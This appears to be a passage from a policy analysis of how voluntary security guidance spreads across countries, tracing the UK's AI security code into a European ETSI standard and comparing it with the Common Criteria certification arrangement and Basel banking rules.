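A company that sells in several countries would rather meet one set of security expectations than a different set in each, and its customers can spread those expectations further. The British government counted on this when it proposed its code. One reason it gave in its *Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI* was that many organisations adopting AI don't know what security to expect from developers. It also wanted developers to compete on security. In the foreword, the minister responsible, Viscount Camrose, wrote that 47 per cent of organisations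 using AI had no specific AI security practices.

Under the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), an organisation that works with an outside provider must carry out due diligence on it and should check that the provider follows the code too. If a British bank does this, it may question a model supplier in California about a code that no American law mentions. The supplier can then reuse its answers for customers in other countries.

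Lawyers add to the pressure. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), a law firm's note to clients about the May guidance on agents, tells them to expect more demands for compliance and to build "defensible records of risk mitigation". The firm presumably thinks a court, an insurer or a client's own board may one day ask why the client ignored the agencies. But this advice also invites mock compliance, because producing records is easier than restricting agents.

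Market pressure also depends on what buyers can see, and they can see prices far more easily than agents' permissions. Unless somebody tests products against a common requirement, the more careful supplier has higher costs but no advantage with buyers.

### Purchasing conditions

A large enough customer can make guidance compulsory for its suppliers without any new law. Governments are the most important of these customers because they buy a great deal and publish their terms.

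The US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, passed in December 2025, told the Pentagon to write a security framework for AI and machine learning and to put it into its contract rules. The act points the Pentagon towards existing American frameworks to build on, particularly those of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that writes most federal technical guidance. Crowell & Moring likewise treat federal purchasing requirements as a development alongside the joint guidance rather than a result of it.

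In August 2025, NIST proposed a series of control overlays for AI, including overlays for single agents and groups of agents. Each overlay adapts controls from NIST's general security catalogue to one kind of system. Federal agencies already have to use the catalogue, so an overlay can reach them and their contractors through existing duties. The catalogue has included least privilege since its first edition in 2005, and NIST can apply that principle to agents without allied guidance.

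In the documented cases, joint guidance has mostly borrowed from national documents rather than the other way round. The UK NCSC and its partners aligned the 2023 guidelines closely with NIST's framework for secure software development. In 2026 the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advised organisations to fit their controls on AI agents to NIST's zero-trust architecture, a design in which no user or device gets access merely because it is already inside the network. They also referred buyers of agents to American documents on the software bill of materials, a list of every component in a product. A purchasing department could require that list in a contract, but it could do much less with most of the joint text's other recommendations, which lack a clear test of whether they have been met.

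### From the 2023 guidelines to a European standard

The path from the 2023 guidelines to a European standard is easy to trace because each document is still public and some sentences barely change from one to the next. The table traces one requirement, which limits what an AI system may do to other systems.

| Date | Document | The requirement | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2023 | Joint guidelines | Providers apply "appropriate restrictions to the possible actions" of AI components, with fail-safes if necessary | Starting point |
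| May 2024 | Draft UK code | Developers and operators "shall" grant only the permissions the system needs, and assess the risk | Named duty-holders; a note on limiting the system's identities and on fail-safes |
| Jan 2025 | Final UK code | The same, now also covering data sources | Note on identities and fail-safes gone |
| Apr 2025 | ETSI technical specification | The code's thirteen principles in ETSI's format | 2023 guidelines become a normative reference |
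| Dec 2025 | ETSI European standard | Word for word the final UK code | 2023 guidelines become background reading |
| May 2026 | Joint guidance on agents | The minimum access for the task, checked at each request, with credentials that expire | Much stricter, but not presented as coming from the standard |

The 2023 guidelines use the words "least privilege" in a line about who may use an AI system's functions. They cover limits on the system's own actions separately and more vaguely. In its draft code, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology turned those limits into a provision that a reviewer could check. The provision said who had to act and limited permissions to what the system needs in order to function. It also used "shall", the word standards bodies use for requirements, but because the code is voluntary, "shall" marks only what an organisation must do to claim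 that it follows the code.

The UK government wrote in its consultation paper that the draft code "is based on" the 2023 guidelines. Eight of the draft's twelve principles have exactly the same headings as sections of the guidelines, including "Secure your supply chain" and "Document your data, models and prompts".

The consultation drew 123 responses, five of them from governments. *Cyber Security of AI Code of Practice and Technical Standard*, a set of slides from the UK NCSC, reports that 80 per cent supported the approach and 11 per cent opposed it, and that the most common request was for more help with putting the code into practice. The final version widened the rule on permissions to cover data sources as well as other systems. This helps protect systems that read company files or web pages, where an attacker may have hidden instructions. The final version also dropped the fail-safes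 and the note that the system's identities should have only the access they need, though a new provision that systems must withstand failure partly covers the fail-safes.

Some other requirements became weaker and others stronger. The draft required organisations to review their security training at least every six months, while the final version requires them to do so only "regularly". Developers and operators no longer had to adopt appropriate access controls, only to evaluate their existing ones and identify appropriate measures. But keeping logs went from a recommendation to a requirement, as did publishing cryptographic hashes, which let customers check that nobody has altered a model.

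The biggest loss of content came earlier, between the guidelines and the code. In keeping with secure by design, the agencies wanted providers in 2023 to ship products with the most secure settings switched on and to supply high-quality audit logs at no extra charge, which would have cost suppliers money. The code on AI has no requirement on default settings or free logs, and it divides duties among developers, operators and those who control data. The government presented it as an addendum to a separate code for software makers, but that division of labour explains only part of the omission.

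As planned from the start, the department then took the code to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), whose members include companies and agencies from well beyond Europe. According to the UK government's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), the page that accompanied the final code, ETSI would use the text as the basis for a global standard, and the government would then update its own code to match.

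ETSI published *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* as a technical specification in April 2025. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*, it breaks the thirteen principles into 72 items that an organisation can track. It also lists the 2023 guidelines as a normative reference, which ETSI's rules define as a document that a user needs in order to apply the specification. This may add little to the guidelines' standing, because the list has 21 entries, including an Amazon white paper and a test version of OpenAI's safety framework, and a company seems unlikely to treat them all as necessary.

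In December 2025 the ETSI text became a European standard, EN 304 223, after a three-month approval procedure. Digital Watch's *New ETSI standard defines cybersecurity rules for AI systems* notes that national standards bodies approved it. The sentence on permissions is identical to the one in the British code, down to an unnecessary comma before a bracket. The definition of end-users still mentions the expectations that "the voluntary Code" has placed on developers, although the standard is a separate document. The list of normative references is now empty, and all the outside sources, including the 2023 guidelines, have moved to a list of material that may be useful but isn't needed for conformance. The standard therefore gives some formal standing to a requirement derived from the allied guidelines, but no longer to the guidelines themselves.

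The new version also explains which of its roles correspond to providers and deployers under the EU's AI Act, and refers to a companion document on assessing whether a system conforms. Assessors can use these additions, which makes them the most practical difference between the standard and the joint guidance.

Members' standards bodies have to publish a European standard as a national one and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. The deadline for this one was 30 September 2026. Estonia's edition of the ETSI text has been valid since 31 December 2025, and Slovenia published the text a week later. Two Estonian agencies had signed the 2023 guidelines but no Slovenian agency had, so the standard reached a country beyond the signatories. Slovenia's adoption is weak evidence of persuasion, though, because members have to publish European standards. The standard also does not bind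 any Slovenian company.

In May 2026 the agencies that had started the chain, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners, listed both the British code and the European standard under "Other resources" at the end of their guidance on agents. None of their recommendations relies on either. They describe the relevant standards as immature, and their advice on access goes well beyond the European standard's single sentence on the subject. They also restored what the British had cut, with a section on agents' identities and a recommendation that agents stop and ask a person when in doubt.

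The British centre gave EN 304 223 a bigger role in its own advice on agents that month. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the centre presented the standard as best practice and recommended giving agents the least access they need "for the shortest time required". The standard itself sets no limit on how long access may last, so people who read the advice and then buy a certified product may expect more than the standard requires.

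This chain is mostly one government promoting its own text. British officials led the guidelines, wrote the code, submitted it to ETSI, and explained the result to a Polish audience in 2025. International involvement was real at two points, the co-sealing and the vote on the standard. Accounts of the standard's origins also differ. *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, from the trade association techUK, traces the standard to both the joint guidelines and the British code, while Cadzow's *Polish presidency AI workshop* traces the earlier specification only to the British consultation.

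### The connected-device precedent

Voluntary British guidance had spread across borders before. In 2018 Britain published a voluntary code of thirteen guidelines for consumer connected devices such as cameras, door locks and smart speakers. ETSI turned the code into a technical specification in 2019 and into a European standard, EN 303 645, in 2020. Singapore and Finland used that standard for security labels on consumer products. In 2022 Parliament passed the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act, which the UK government describes as building on the 2018 code. The Act's security duties took effect in April 2024.

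Only three of the thirteen guidelines became binding at that point. Manufacturers may not ship devices with a universal default password, must publish a way for people to report security flaws, and must state how long they will supply security updates. The maximum fine is the higher of £10 million and 4 per cent of worldwide revenue.

Compliance with the second of these duties is easy to measure, because anyone can look for a reporting channel on a company's website. Annual surveys of several hundred device makers worldwide for the IoT Security Foundation, an industry body, found that about one in ten had a public disclosure policy in 2018. By 2022, with a voluntary code and standard in place, about a quarter did. In 2024, the year the duties took effect, a little over a third did.

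These figures partly support both sides. The share more than doubled before anyone had to comply, so voluntary guidance had some effect. But the rise was slow, and the British government had been saying since 2019 that it planned to legislate, so some companies were probably preparing for the law rather than following the code. The sharper rise came with the law, and even then most of the companies in the sample had no policy. These surveys have no comparison group, their samples changed from year to year, and a published email address does not prove that anyone reads the messages. The surveys are still better evidence than anything available for AI guidance.

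The precedent makes a British law on AI security conceivable, and officials already have experience turning one code into law. It also suggests that such a law might include only some of the guidance. The three duties that became law are short, and an outsider can check two of them from the box or the website. The rule about an AI system's permissions is longer, and an outsider cannot check it that way.

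Despite adoption by ETSI, the European Union relied on a different set of standards for its own binding rules on wireless devices. These came from CEN and CENELEC, the other two European standards bodies.

### European law and national guides

The EU's AI Act separately covers some of the same ground. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of cyber security and mentions attacks such as data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the material a model learns from. It cites no allied guidance and could hardly have started from it, since the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, two and a half years before the first joint text. If anything, the agencies borrowed from the EU. A footnote in the 2023 guidelines defines a provider in terms that closely follow the Commission's proposal.

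The influence could still come through harmonised standards. These are European standards that the Commission has requested and then cited in the EU's Official Journal, and a company that follows one is legally presumed to meet the corresponding part of the Act. That would give companies a strong reason to follow the standard even though it remained voluntary. British officials said one purpose of upgrading the ETSI specification to a European standard was alignment with the AI Act. But the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, not ETSI, to write the Act's harmonised standards, and Estonia's catalogue entry for EN 304 223 lists no directive or regulation that it supports. Following the ETSI standard may well make a company more secure, but it doesn't give the company the legal presumption.

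National guides outside Europe draw on the joint texts to varying degrees. Singapore's appears to draw on them heavily, judging by its headings. Japan's cyber security centre and Cabinet Office both co-sealed the 2023 guidelines, but the government's general *AI Guidelines for Business*, published in April 2024, grew out of earlier Japanese guidelines and the G7's Hiroshima process, which produced a set of principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The 2023 guidelines also recommend the Hiroshima documents as further reading. China has a policy on AI agents as well, which Crowell & Moring mention alongside the American and European measures, and no allied agency helped write it. Governments evidently see a need for rules on agents whether or not the Five Eyes have published any.

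### Shared experts and shared sources

The 2023 guidelines and the later documents may instead resemble each other because the same small group of specialists wrote them from the same few sources. In that case, the later documents would look much the same even if the guidelines had never existed.

Besides NIST, two sources are cited almost everywhere: OWASP, a volunteer organisation that publishes ranked lists of software weaknesses, and MITRE, an American non-profit that maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The 2023 guidelines from the UK NCSC and its partners cite both organisations, for threat modelling and for AI-specific threats. The British code tags most of its thirteen principles with sources, including OWASP under ten and the 2023 guidelines under seven. The European standard keeps the same tags.

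Some of the same people also work on more than one of these documents. The British government commissioned John Sotiropoulos, who co-leads OWASP's list for applications built on large language models, to write the guide to its code. That guide then went to ETSI as the companion to the standard. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed to the 2023 guidelines, and the code cites papers by all three.

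Timing also weakens the case that the guidelines were the source, at least for the requirement in the table. OWASP published its first list of ten risks for language models in August 2023, three months before the joint text. One entry, "excessive agency", covers systems that can do more than their task requires and recommends cutting their permissions to the minimum. Someone who had read only OWASP and NIST could have written the British rule on permissions.

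Two documents can both recommend securing the supply chain because that advice is common, but eight British headings are much less likely to match the guidelines word for word by accident. The department also said that it had started from the guidelines. The claim that they shaped the structure of the code and the standard is therefore about as secure as such causal claims get. The guidelines probably also affected the timing, since they gave the British government a text that eighteen countries had already endorsed and that it could take to ETSI within fifteen months.

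The rival explanation better accounts for the content of the guidance. Asset inventories, incident plans and least privilege were standard advice before 2023, while the more distinctive demand for free audit logs did not spread. The advice that spread was largely what security specialists in all these countries already believed, as Downs and colleagues' selection argument would predict.

The two explanations may also conflict less than they seem to. On Slaughter's and Raustiala's account, a network of officials works partly by gathering common knowledge and publishing it under a recognised name. A head of security who has long known about least privilege may find it easier to get board funding for it by citing a European standard. Whether that happens depends on budgets and permissions inside companies, so comparing documents cannot settle the question.

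## How the Common Criteria arrangement recognises security certificates

Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, governments accept each other's IT security certificates. The arrangement is as voluntary as the AI guidance, but it has run for more than 25 years and produced over 5,000 public certificates, so researchers can check some of its effects on security.

### Three sets of criteria become one

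Governments that bought commercial operating systems in the 1970s and 1980s could not assume that the software controlled access to files correctly. The US Department of Defense responded with the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, usually called the Orange Book, which sorted systems into classes such as C2. *As You Like It!*, a retrospective by the evaluation laboratory atsec, quotes the American slogan of the time, "C2 by 92!" France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom wrote a European equivalent, and Canada based its own criteria on the American ones.

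A vendor with customers in North America and Europe could pay for two evaluations of the same software. Microsoft obtained both the American and the European rating for Windows NT, according to RCP Magazine's *Windows 2000 Achieves Common Criteria Security Certification* (2002).

The governments behind the three schemes merged them in the mid-1990s. According to the history on the Common Criteria website, they wanted to avoid repeat evaluations of products for international markets. In 1999 the merged criteria became an international standard, ISO/IEC 15408.

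Even with a common standard, a German agency could insist on a German laboratory and so duplicate an evaluation done elsewhere. To avoid such duplication, Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States signed an arrangement in October 1998 to accept each other's certificates. It covered the lower four of the standard's seven evaluation levels, according to *Information Assurance* (2006), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's auditors. A wider arrangement followed in May 2000.

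The standard has spread beyond the arrangement's members. Sun, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria*, note that China has adopted it as a national standard and that Russia uses it in its own certification scheme, though neither country is a member. A vendor certified in Beijing has met requirements written in much the same terms as those for a vendor certified in Paris, but the members have not agreed to accept the Chinese certificate.

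### How Windows 2000 got its certificate

Microsoft spent three years and millions of dollars getting Windows 2000 certified, and received the certificate in October 2002. The process had six steps.

1. Microsoft decided what the laboratory would examine, which the standard calls the target of evaluation. Microsoft's *The New Common Criteria Security Evaluation Scheme and the Windows 2000 Evaluation* lists the Professional, Server and Advanced Server editions, each with Service Pack 3 and one further fix. A vendor may leave parts of a product out.
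2. It wrote a security target, the document that sets out what the product protects against and how. In an example from Sun and colleagues, the threat is that an attacker intercepts a product's communications. The vendor answers with an objective, such as keeping files secret on their way to a server, and then chooses matching requirements from the standard's catalogue. It may also make assumptions about the product's surroundings, for instance that no insecure network connects to it.
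3. It claimed to meet a protection profile, a shared set of security requirements for one class of product. Profiles are optional. Microsoft used the Controlled Access Protection Profile, which American officials had derived from the old C2 class.
4. A laboratory run by the contractor SAIC evaluated the software. At the level Microsoft chose, evaluators study the design documents and part of the code, repeat some of the developer's tests, run their own and search for weaknesses. The vendor chooses and pays the laboratory.
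5. The national certification body checked the laboratory's work. In the United States this is the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which the NSA and NIST founded in 1997 and the NSA now runs. Its staff review the results as the evaluation proceeds.
6. NIAP issued the certificate and added Windows 2000 to its public list. The validation report, which the sec-certs project keeps online, gives the result as Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) 4, with an extra requirement for the systematic repair of flaws. It adds that no US agency endorses the product or offers a warranty.

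Fifteen countries accepted Common Criteria certificates at the time, and their governments could now buy Windows 2000 without evaluating it themselves.

The EAL is the part of the certificate that buyers and salespeople quote most often. GAO summarises the seven levels roughly as follows.

| Level | What evaluators look at | How far the checking goes |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functions | Independent tests against a specification, where threats are not serious |
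| EAL2 | Structure | Low to moderate assurance |
| EAL3 | Method | Spot checks of the vendor's tests, and evidence that the vendor looked for obvious flaws |
| EAL4 | Method and design | An independent search for obvious flaws in ordinary commercial products |
| EAL5 | Semiformal design | The product must resist attackers of moderate ability |
| EAL6 | Verified semiformal design | The product must resist highly able attackers |
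| EAL7 | Formal design | Full independent confirmation of the vendor's tests, for extremely high-risk uses |

A higher assurance level means more checking, which usually costs more. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) reports that a certificate usually costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more and takes months or even years. The security target determines what the evaluators check, so two products at EAL4 can have quite different security features, and an EAL2 product may suit a buyer better than an EAL4 one.

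### What the members agreed to

The members of the Common Criteria arrangement replaced its 2000 text with a revised one in 2014 and ratified it that September. The central commitment is mild. In the earlier wording, each participant "should recognise" the certificates that other members authorise, provided that the evaluators used the accepted criteria and methods professionally.

Article 18 states that the arrangement has no binding effect in law and that the members will not try to enforce it in court. If Germany turned down a Canadian certificate without giving a reason, Canada could complain, but neither Canada nor the vendor could sue.

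Article 3 lets a member decline a certificate when recognising it would conflict with national, international or EU law. It also allows refusal when a buyer wants the product to protect classified information, the use that matters most to signals intelligence agencies. The United States did not make full use of the exception for classified information. From 2002, its purchasing policy for national security systems, which include those that hold classified information, accepted foreign certificates issued under the arrangement as one kind of evaluation.

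Under Article 6, which covers quality, other members should assess every certification body at least every five years. The assessments are voluntary, but a body that avoided them would give the others a reason to doubt its certificates.

Joining the arrangement is harder than staying in it. Under Article 9, existing members must agree unanimously to admit a new one, so a single member can keep a country out. A country that wants to issue certificates as well as accept them must also pass what the Common Criteria website calls a shadow certification, in which assessors from other members observe its certification body doing real work on a product.

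Under Article 11, members should first try to settle disagreements by negotiation, with help from the management committee on which they all sit. If that fails, the strongest response the arrangement allows is for a member to choose not to recognise the disputed certificates.

According to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, a summary by the German agency BSI, the 2014 text covers evaluations up to EAL2, plus those that strictly follow a protection profile the members developed jointly. The older text went up to EAL4.

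### Why agencies kept to terms that none could enforce

Downs and colleagues would expect a voluntary agreement to survive either because it requires little of its members or because members who cheat face a punishment that hurts them. Both reasons partly apply to the Common Criteria arrangement.

Recognition cost the agencies little because vendors paid for the evaluations, and each new member added products that the others could buy. In February 2006 the American list had 127 evaluated products, while the list for the whole arrangement had 247. If the longer list included the American products, as seems likely, recognition nearly doubled the choice for American buyers. It also carried little risk for the agencies, which could refuse certificates for classified uses. Levels above EAL4 stayed outside the arrangement, and in the United States the NSA itself tested anything beyond that level.

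The punishment in Article 11 does very little harm to the member that uses it. A country that stops recognising a careless certification body's work loses only access to some certificates it no longer trusts, whereas a country that punishes a trading partner with tariffs also raises prices for its own consumers. The careless country's vendors lose more, because their certificates no longer give them access to foreign government markets, and they are likely to complain to their own government. The threat works best on countries that issue certificates, since a country that only accepts them has none for others to refuse.

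Members can also see enough of each other's work to know when to be concerned, because every scheme publishes its certificates and reports and assessors visit the schemes. The AI guidance has no equivalent system of publication and visits.

The evidence that members honoured their commitments is indirect. Nobody appears to publish a count of refused certificates, so the evidence consists of the arrangement's growing membership and its survival. From 2012 onwards, when trust declined, members also narrowed what they recognise. This makes it harder to credit the arrangement with high compliance, because members loosened terms that some of them had come to find too demanding.

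### Members, certificates and purchasing rules

The arrangement grew from five founding governments to 22 by 2006 and 31 by March 2021. The current list, Common Criteria's *Members of the CCRA*, also has 31, of which 18 issue certificates and 13 only accept them. The United Kingdom, once a major issuer, now only accepts them. The issuers include the NSA, its Canadian counterpart, and the agencies from Australia, France, Germany and Singapore that have signed AI guidance.

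According to atsec, the number of evaluations grew from a handful a year to more than 400 by about 2017. *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) counts a total of 5,394 certificates by 2024. In the 2023 data, 1,631 certificates were active and 3,725 were archived.

Vendors and buyers also came to rely more on shared requirements. atsec estimates that the share of evaluations based on a protection profile rose from under 5 per cent to over 70 per cent in about ten years. This makes certificates easier to compare, since evaluators check two firewalls with the same profile against the same list. The shift is clearer evidence of convergence than the growth in membership, but it concerns what vendors promise and laboratories check, not what happens to the products after installation.

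The arrangement's main purpose was to spare vendors repeat evaluations, but nobody seems to have counted how many it prevented. Windows 2000 needed one certificate, whereas Windows NT had needed two. If each of the 5,394 certificates had spared its vendor just one repeat at, say, $200,000, vendors would have saved about $1.1 billion in total. The true figure could be far lower, because many vendors sell mainly at home, or far higher, because some sell to governments in a dozen member countries. GAO lists the saving among the benefits to vendors but gives no estimate.

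Demand for certificates came largely from purchasing rules. In January 2000 the committee that sets security policy for American national security systems issued NSTISSP No. 11, which required agencies buying commercial security products for those systems to choose evaluated ones from July 2002. Agencies could delay compliance case by case if no evaluated product met their needs. The American list of evaluated products grew from about 20 in January 2002 to 127 in February 2006, when another 142 were in evaluation.

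The timing suggests that the rule drove much of this growth, although the American scheme was young and would probably have grown anyway. Vendors' behaviour also suggests this. Jarvis (2004), a defender of the criteria, observed in the blog post *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* that few vendors had bothered with protection profiles until the policy arrived with a set of them. Some demand was voluntary. Ten federal agencies told GAO they had used the scheme to buy products for systems the policy did not cover.

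The Common Criteria arrangement was non-binding, but a binding rule inside one large government gave vendors a reason to use it. No comparable rule supports the AI guidance.

### Whether certified products are more secure

Critics and defenders of the criteria began arguing over this as soon as Windows 2000 was certified. Microsoft (2002) announced that the laboratory had conducted "rigorous and exhaustive testing at the source-code level", and called the result evidence of its commitment to "more secure systems".

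In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University who was building a rival operating system, disagreed on nearly every point. He started from the protection profile. According to its text, the profile suits a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" and protects against casual or accidental attempts to break in, but not against determined attackers. Shapiro took this to mean that a buyer who relied on the certificate should not connect the computer to the internet, use email or install software from anyone they did not fully trust, restrictions that hardly any Windows customer followed.

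Shapiro illustrated the wider problem with a hypothetical example. A customer needs software that paints the screen black, and a vendor sells a program that reliably paints it red. The vendor can get an EAL4 certificate for the red program, even though it doesn't do what the customer needs. The level is meaningful only alongside the requirements that the evaluators tested.

Shapiro also objected that an EAL4 evaluation checks paperwork and includes essentially no code inspection. Jarvis refuted this by quoting the evaluators' manual, which calls for them to study "a subset of the implementation" and to keep sampling if they find cause for concern. The manual also contradicts Microsoft's use of "exhaustive". The two writers disagreed less than it seems on the main issue. Jarvis granted that the profile was too weak for a computer on the internet, noting that it derived from 1985 requirements,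 and Shapiro granted that no better standard profile for operating systems existed. Jarvis blamed buyers who compare products by EAL alone instead of reading the security target. This is a fair defence of the standard, but it asks a lot of customers, since a certificate is meant to spare them most of that work.

GAO looked at the whole American scheme in 2005 and 2006, which gives broader evidence on whether evaluation improves products than an argument about one product. Its auditors interviewed vendors, laboratories and officials, and surveyed 24 federal agencies, all of which replied. Of the 18 agencies that had bought evaluated products, 15 reported benefits, most often help with purchasing decisions, and 10 reported problems. All 10 said the listed products were not the latest versions.

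The most useful evidence for the scheme is the flaws that evaluators found. NIAP officials told GAO that nearly every evaluation uncovered software flaws and that an average evaluation led to two or three fixes. All four vendors that GAO asked about flaws confirmed that evaluators had found some in their products or documents. Six of the seven vendors GAO visited said evaluation had improved how they developed software, which could benefit products that laboratories had not evaluated.

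Those fixes are real improvements in practice, but they are expensive. An evaluation costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, so if it leads to two or three fixes, each costs perhaps $100,000, not counting the value of any better habits. GAO also reported that when evaluators find a flaw in a security feature, the vendor may take the feature out of the evaluation instead of repairing it.

GAO could not determine whether the scheme worked overall because NIAP had not collected data on flaws and fixes. Officials attributed this to confidentiality agreements between laboratories and vendors. GAO recommended collecting summary figures, and the Department of Defense agreed. GAO did not verify the agencies' answers and had no comparison with similar unevaluated products.

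### Matching certificates with known vulnerabilities

For their sec-certs project, Janovsky and colleagues at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic downloaded the documents for every certificate on the Common Criteria website. They then wrote software to match the certified products with entries in the US National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of security flaws. The software compares the vendor, version and product name. When the researchers checked its matches for 100 randomly chosen certificates by hand, 89 per cent were correct.

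They found at least one known vulnerability for 88 of the 1,631 active certificates and 274 of the 3,725 archived ones, or about 5 and 7 per cent. These shares are minimums, because the software could link only 684 certificates to any product in the database. More than half of those 684 had a vulnerability, but that share probably overstates the rate for all certified products, since the database tends to list a product when someone has reported a flaw in it. The true rate could be anywhere between these figures.

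The 362 affected products had 3,114 vulnerabilities, an average of more than eight each. About 59 per cent became public after the product's certification date. The other 41 per cent were already public, but the certified version may have included the patches. The certification documents seldom make clear whether it did. The most common types of weakness, such as buffer overflows, were similar to those other researchers had found in open-source software.

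If thorough evaluation makes products more secure, those evaluated at higher levels should have fewer or milder vulnerabilities. Janovsky and colleagues tested this with rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1. A value near zero means that level and vulnerabilities are unrelated, and a negative value means that higher levels go with fewer or milder vulnerabilities.

| Requirement | Correlation with number of vulnerabilities | Correlation with average severity |
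|---|---|---|
| Overall EAL | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability assessment | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Configuration management scope | −0.07 | −0.35 |

The level of evaluation had almost no correlation with the number of vulnerabilities and a modest one with their severity. Janovsky and colleagues call the severity results strong, which seems overstated for correlations of this size. They also do not separate kinds of product, so vulnerabilities in a simple device with a high level and a complex operating system with a lower one may differ in severity for reasons unrelated to evaluation. Still, one would expect this pattern if evaluators caught some of the worst flaws.

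Defenders of the standard usually respond to bad results by saying that an EAL measures scrutiny, not security. That is correct as a definition, and Sun and colleagues give it too, but they add that when two products have the same necessary security features, the one with the higher level is more secure. The sec-certs correlations do not test that claim because they do not hold the features constant. Still, the response weakens the case for the standard, because governments require certificates in the expectation that more scrutiny means more security. If the number of vulnerabilities barely changes with the level, buyers have less reason to pay for higher levels.

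Vendors can also narrow the scope of an evaluation. Janovsky and colleagues describe a certified network camera whose evaluation treated the local network as always trusted. According to the certification report, attackers have "no chance" of connecting a malicious device to that network. The evaluators therefore probably never tested the interface that an attacker would try first.

Certificates did not keep up well with new flaws either. Vendors can use a maintenance update to keep a certificate valid after a small change to the product. The researchers read 25 updates that followed a published vulnerability. One update fixed three flaws that were already public when the product was certified three years earlier. Several vendors argued that a flaw lay outside the evaluated part of the product and gave their reasons in a document the public cannot see.

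Smart card vulnerabilities are an important gap in the data. Smart cards are among the most carefully evaluated products, but their makers rarely report flaws through the public database, and the researchers found only two distinct vulnerabilities in the whole category. One of them, ROCA, was a serious fault in how a code library from the chipmaker Infineon generated encryption keys. It allowed attackers to recover private keys, and the library was in many certified products, including Estonia's national identity cards.

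In June 2017 an Austrian organisation sent EU members a memo naming two affected products. Estonia's card was not one of them, and the Estonian government learned of the danger only in early September, shortly before local elections in which people could vote online with the card. The certificates could have helped only an expert. A search from the two named products leads to more than a hundred related certificates but not to Estonia's, because its card used a different chip with the same faulty library. Sec-certs links 16 certificates directly to the flaw, and another 119 refer to those.

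The case shows a risk in any system of shared trust. When many governments rely on one evaluation of a component, they save money, but a mistake in that evaluation affects them all. The public record of certificates makes the damage easier to trace afterwards, and buyers of uncertified products usually have no such record.

The evidence supports a modest benefit from certification. Evaluators find flaws, vendors fix some of them, and the worst vulnerabilities seem somewhat rarer in products that received more scrutiny. No study here compares certified products with similar uncertified ones, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

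### Certifying a system that keeps changing

Unlike the AI guidance, a Common Criteria certificate applies to an exact product and version. It also gives the buyer a published list of the vendor's promises, tests of those promises by someone other than the vendor, and a government body's endorsement of the result.

AI systems are hard to certify in this way, partly because a certificate covers an exact version. The Windows 2000 certificate covered a particular service pack and one extra fix, and even with ordinary software, agencies complained that certified versions were out of date. A company that rents a language model over the internet may get a new version without installing anything. Its agent may also behave differently after someone connects a new tool or adds documents to its memory, even if its code hasn't changed.

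AI agents are also harder to test. An evaluator who confirms that Windows refuses to open a file for the wrong user can expect the same refusal tomorrow, but an AI agent may respond differently to the same request.

An evaluation also rests on assumptions about the product's surroundings. The profile for Windows assumed friendly users, and the camera's evaluation assumed a friendly network. For an AI agent, the corresponding assumption would be that nobody hides instructions in the emails and web pages it reads. A certificate based on that assumption would not cover prompt injection and would be of very little use. Without the assumption, the laboratory would have to test the agent against attacks that nobody yet knows how to block reliably.

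A laboratory could already evaluate the parts of an agent system that are ordinary software. It could check whether the service that grants permissions refuses requests outside an agent's task, whether credentials expire on time, and whether an agent can alter its own logs. A protection profile for such a service would not depend on how the model behaves, so the certificate could remain valid if the model changed. The certificate would cover much of what the agencies recommend about least privilege, but not whether the agent uses its permitted access sensibly.

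A certification scheme needs trained validators. In 2006, training a new American validator took one to two years, and NIAP had lost about ten validators in a single year while the queue of products grew. A scheme for AI agents would compete for much scarcer specialists, and governments would have to pay for them before any vendor had a reason to apply.

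## How the Basel Committee spreads bank rules without a treaty

Governments in the Common Criteria arrangement share evaluation results for individual products, while members of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision share a rule on how much capital a bank must hold against its risks. Capital is mainly shareholders' money, and it absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. The Committee cannot make any country adopt the rule, but more than a hundred have adopted some version of it. Supervisors have calculated banks' capital ratios under the rule for decades, so researchers can study changes in the banks themselves as well as in regulations.

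### From Herstatt to Basel III

In June 1974 the West German authorities closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a bank in Cologne that had lost heavily on currency trades. Other banks had already paid it Deutschmarks that day and were still waiting for their dollars in New York. At the end of that year the central bank governors of the Group of Ten (G10), a club of rich economies, set up what became the Basel Committee. Its first agreement, in 1975, divided supervision of a bank's foreign offices between its home country and the countries hosting them.

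Capital became the Committee's main subject in the early 1980s, when Latin American governments struggled to repay their debts and the capital ratios of the big international banks were falling. The supervisors wanted to make banks safer and to end the advantage of banks in countries with looser requirements, which could lend more on the same capital. The 1988 accord, now known as Basel I, set a minimum ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets of 8 per cent, which banks were to meet by the end of 1992. Risk-weighted assets are the sum of a bank's assets, each multiplied by a weight for its riskiness.

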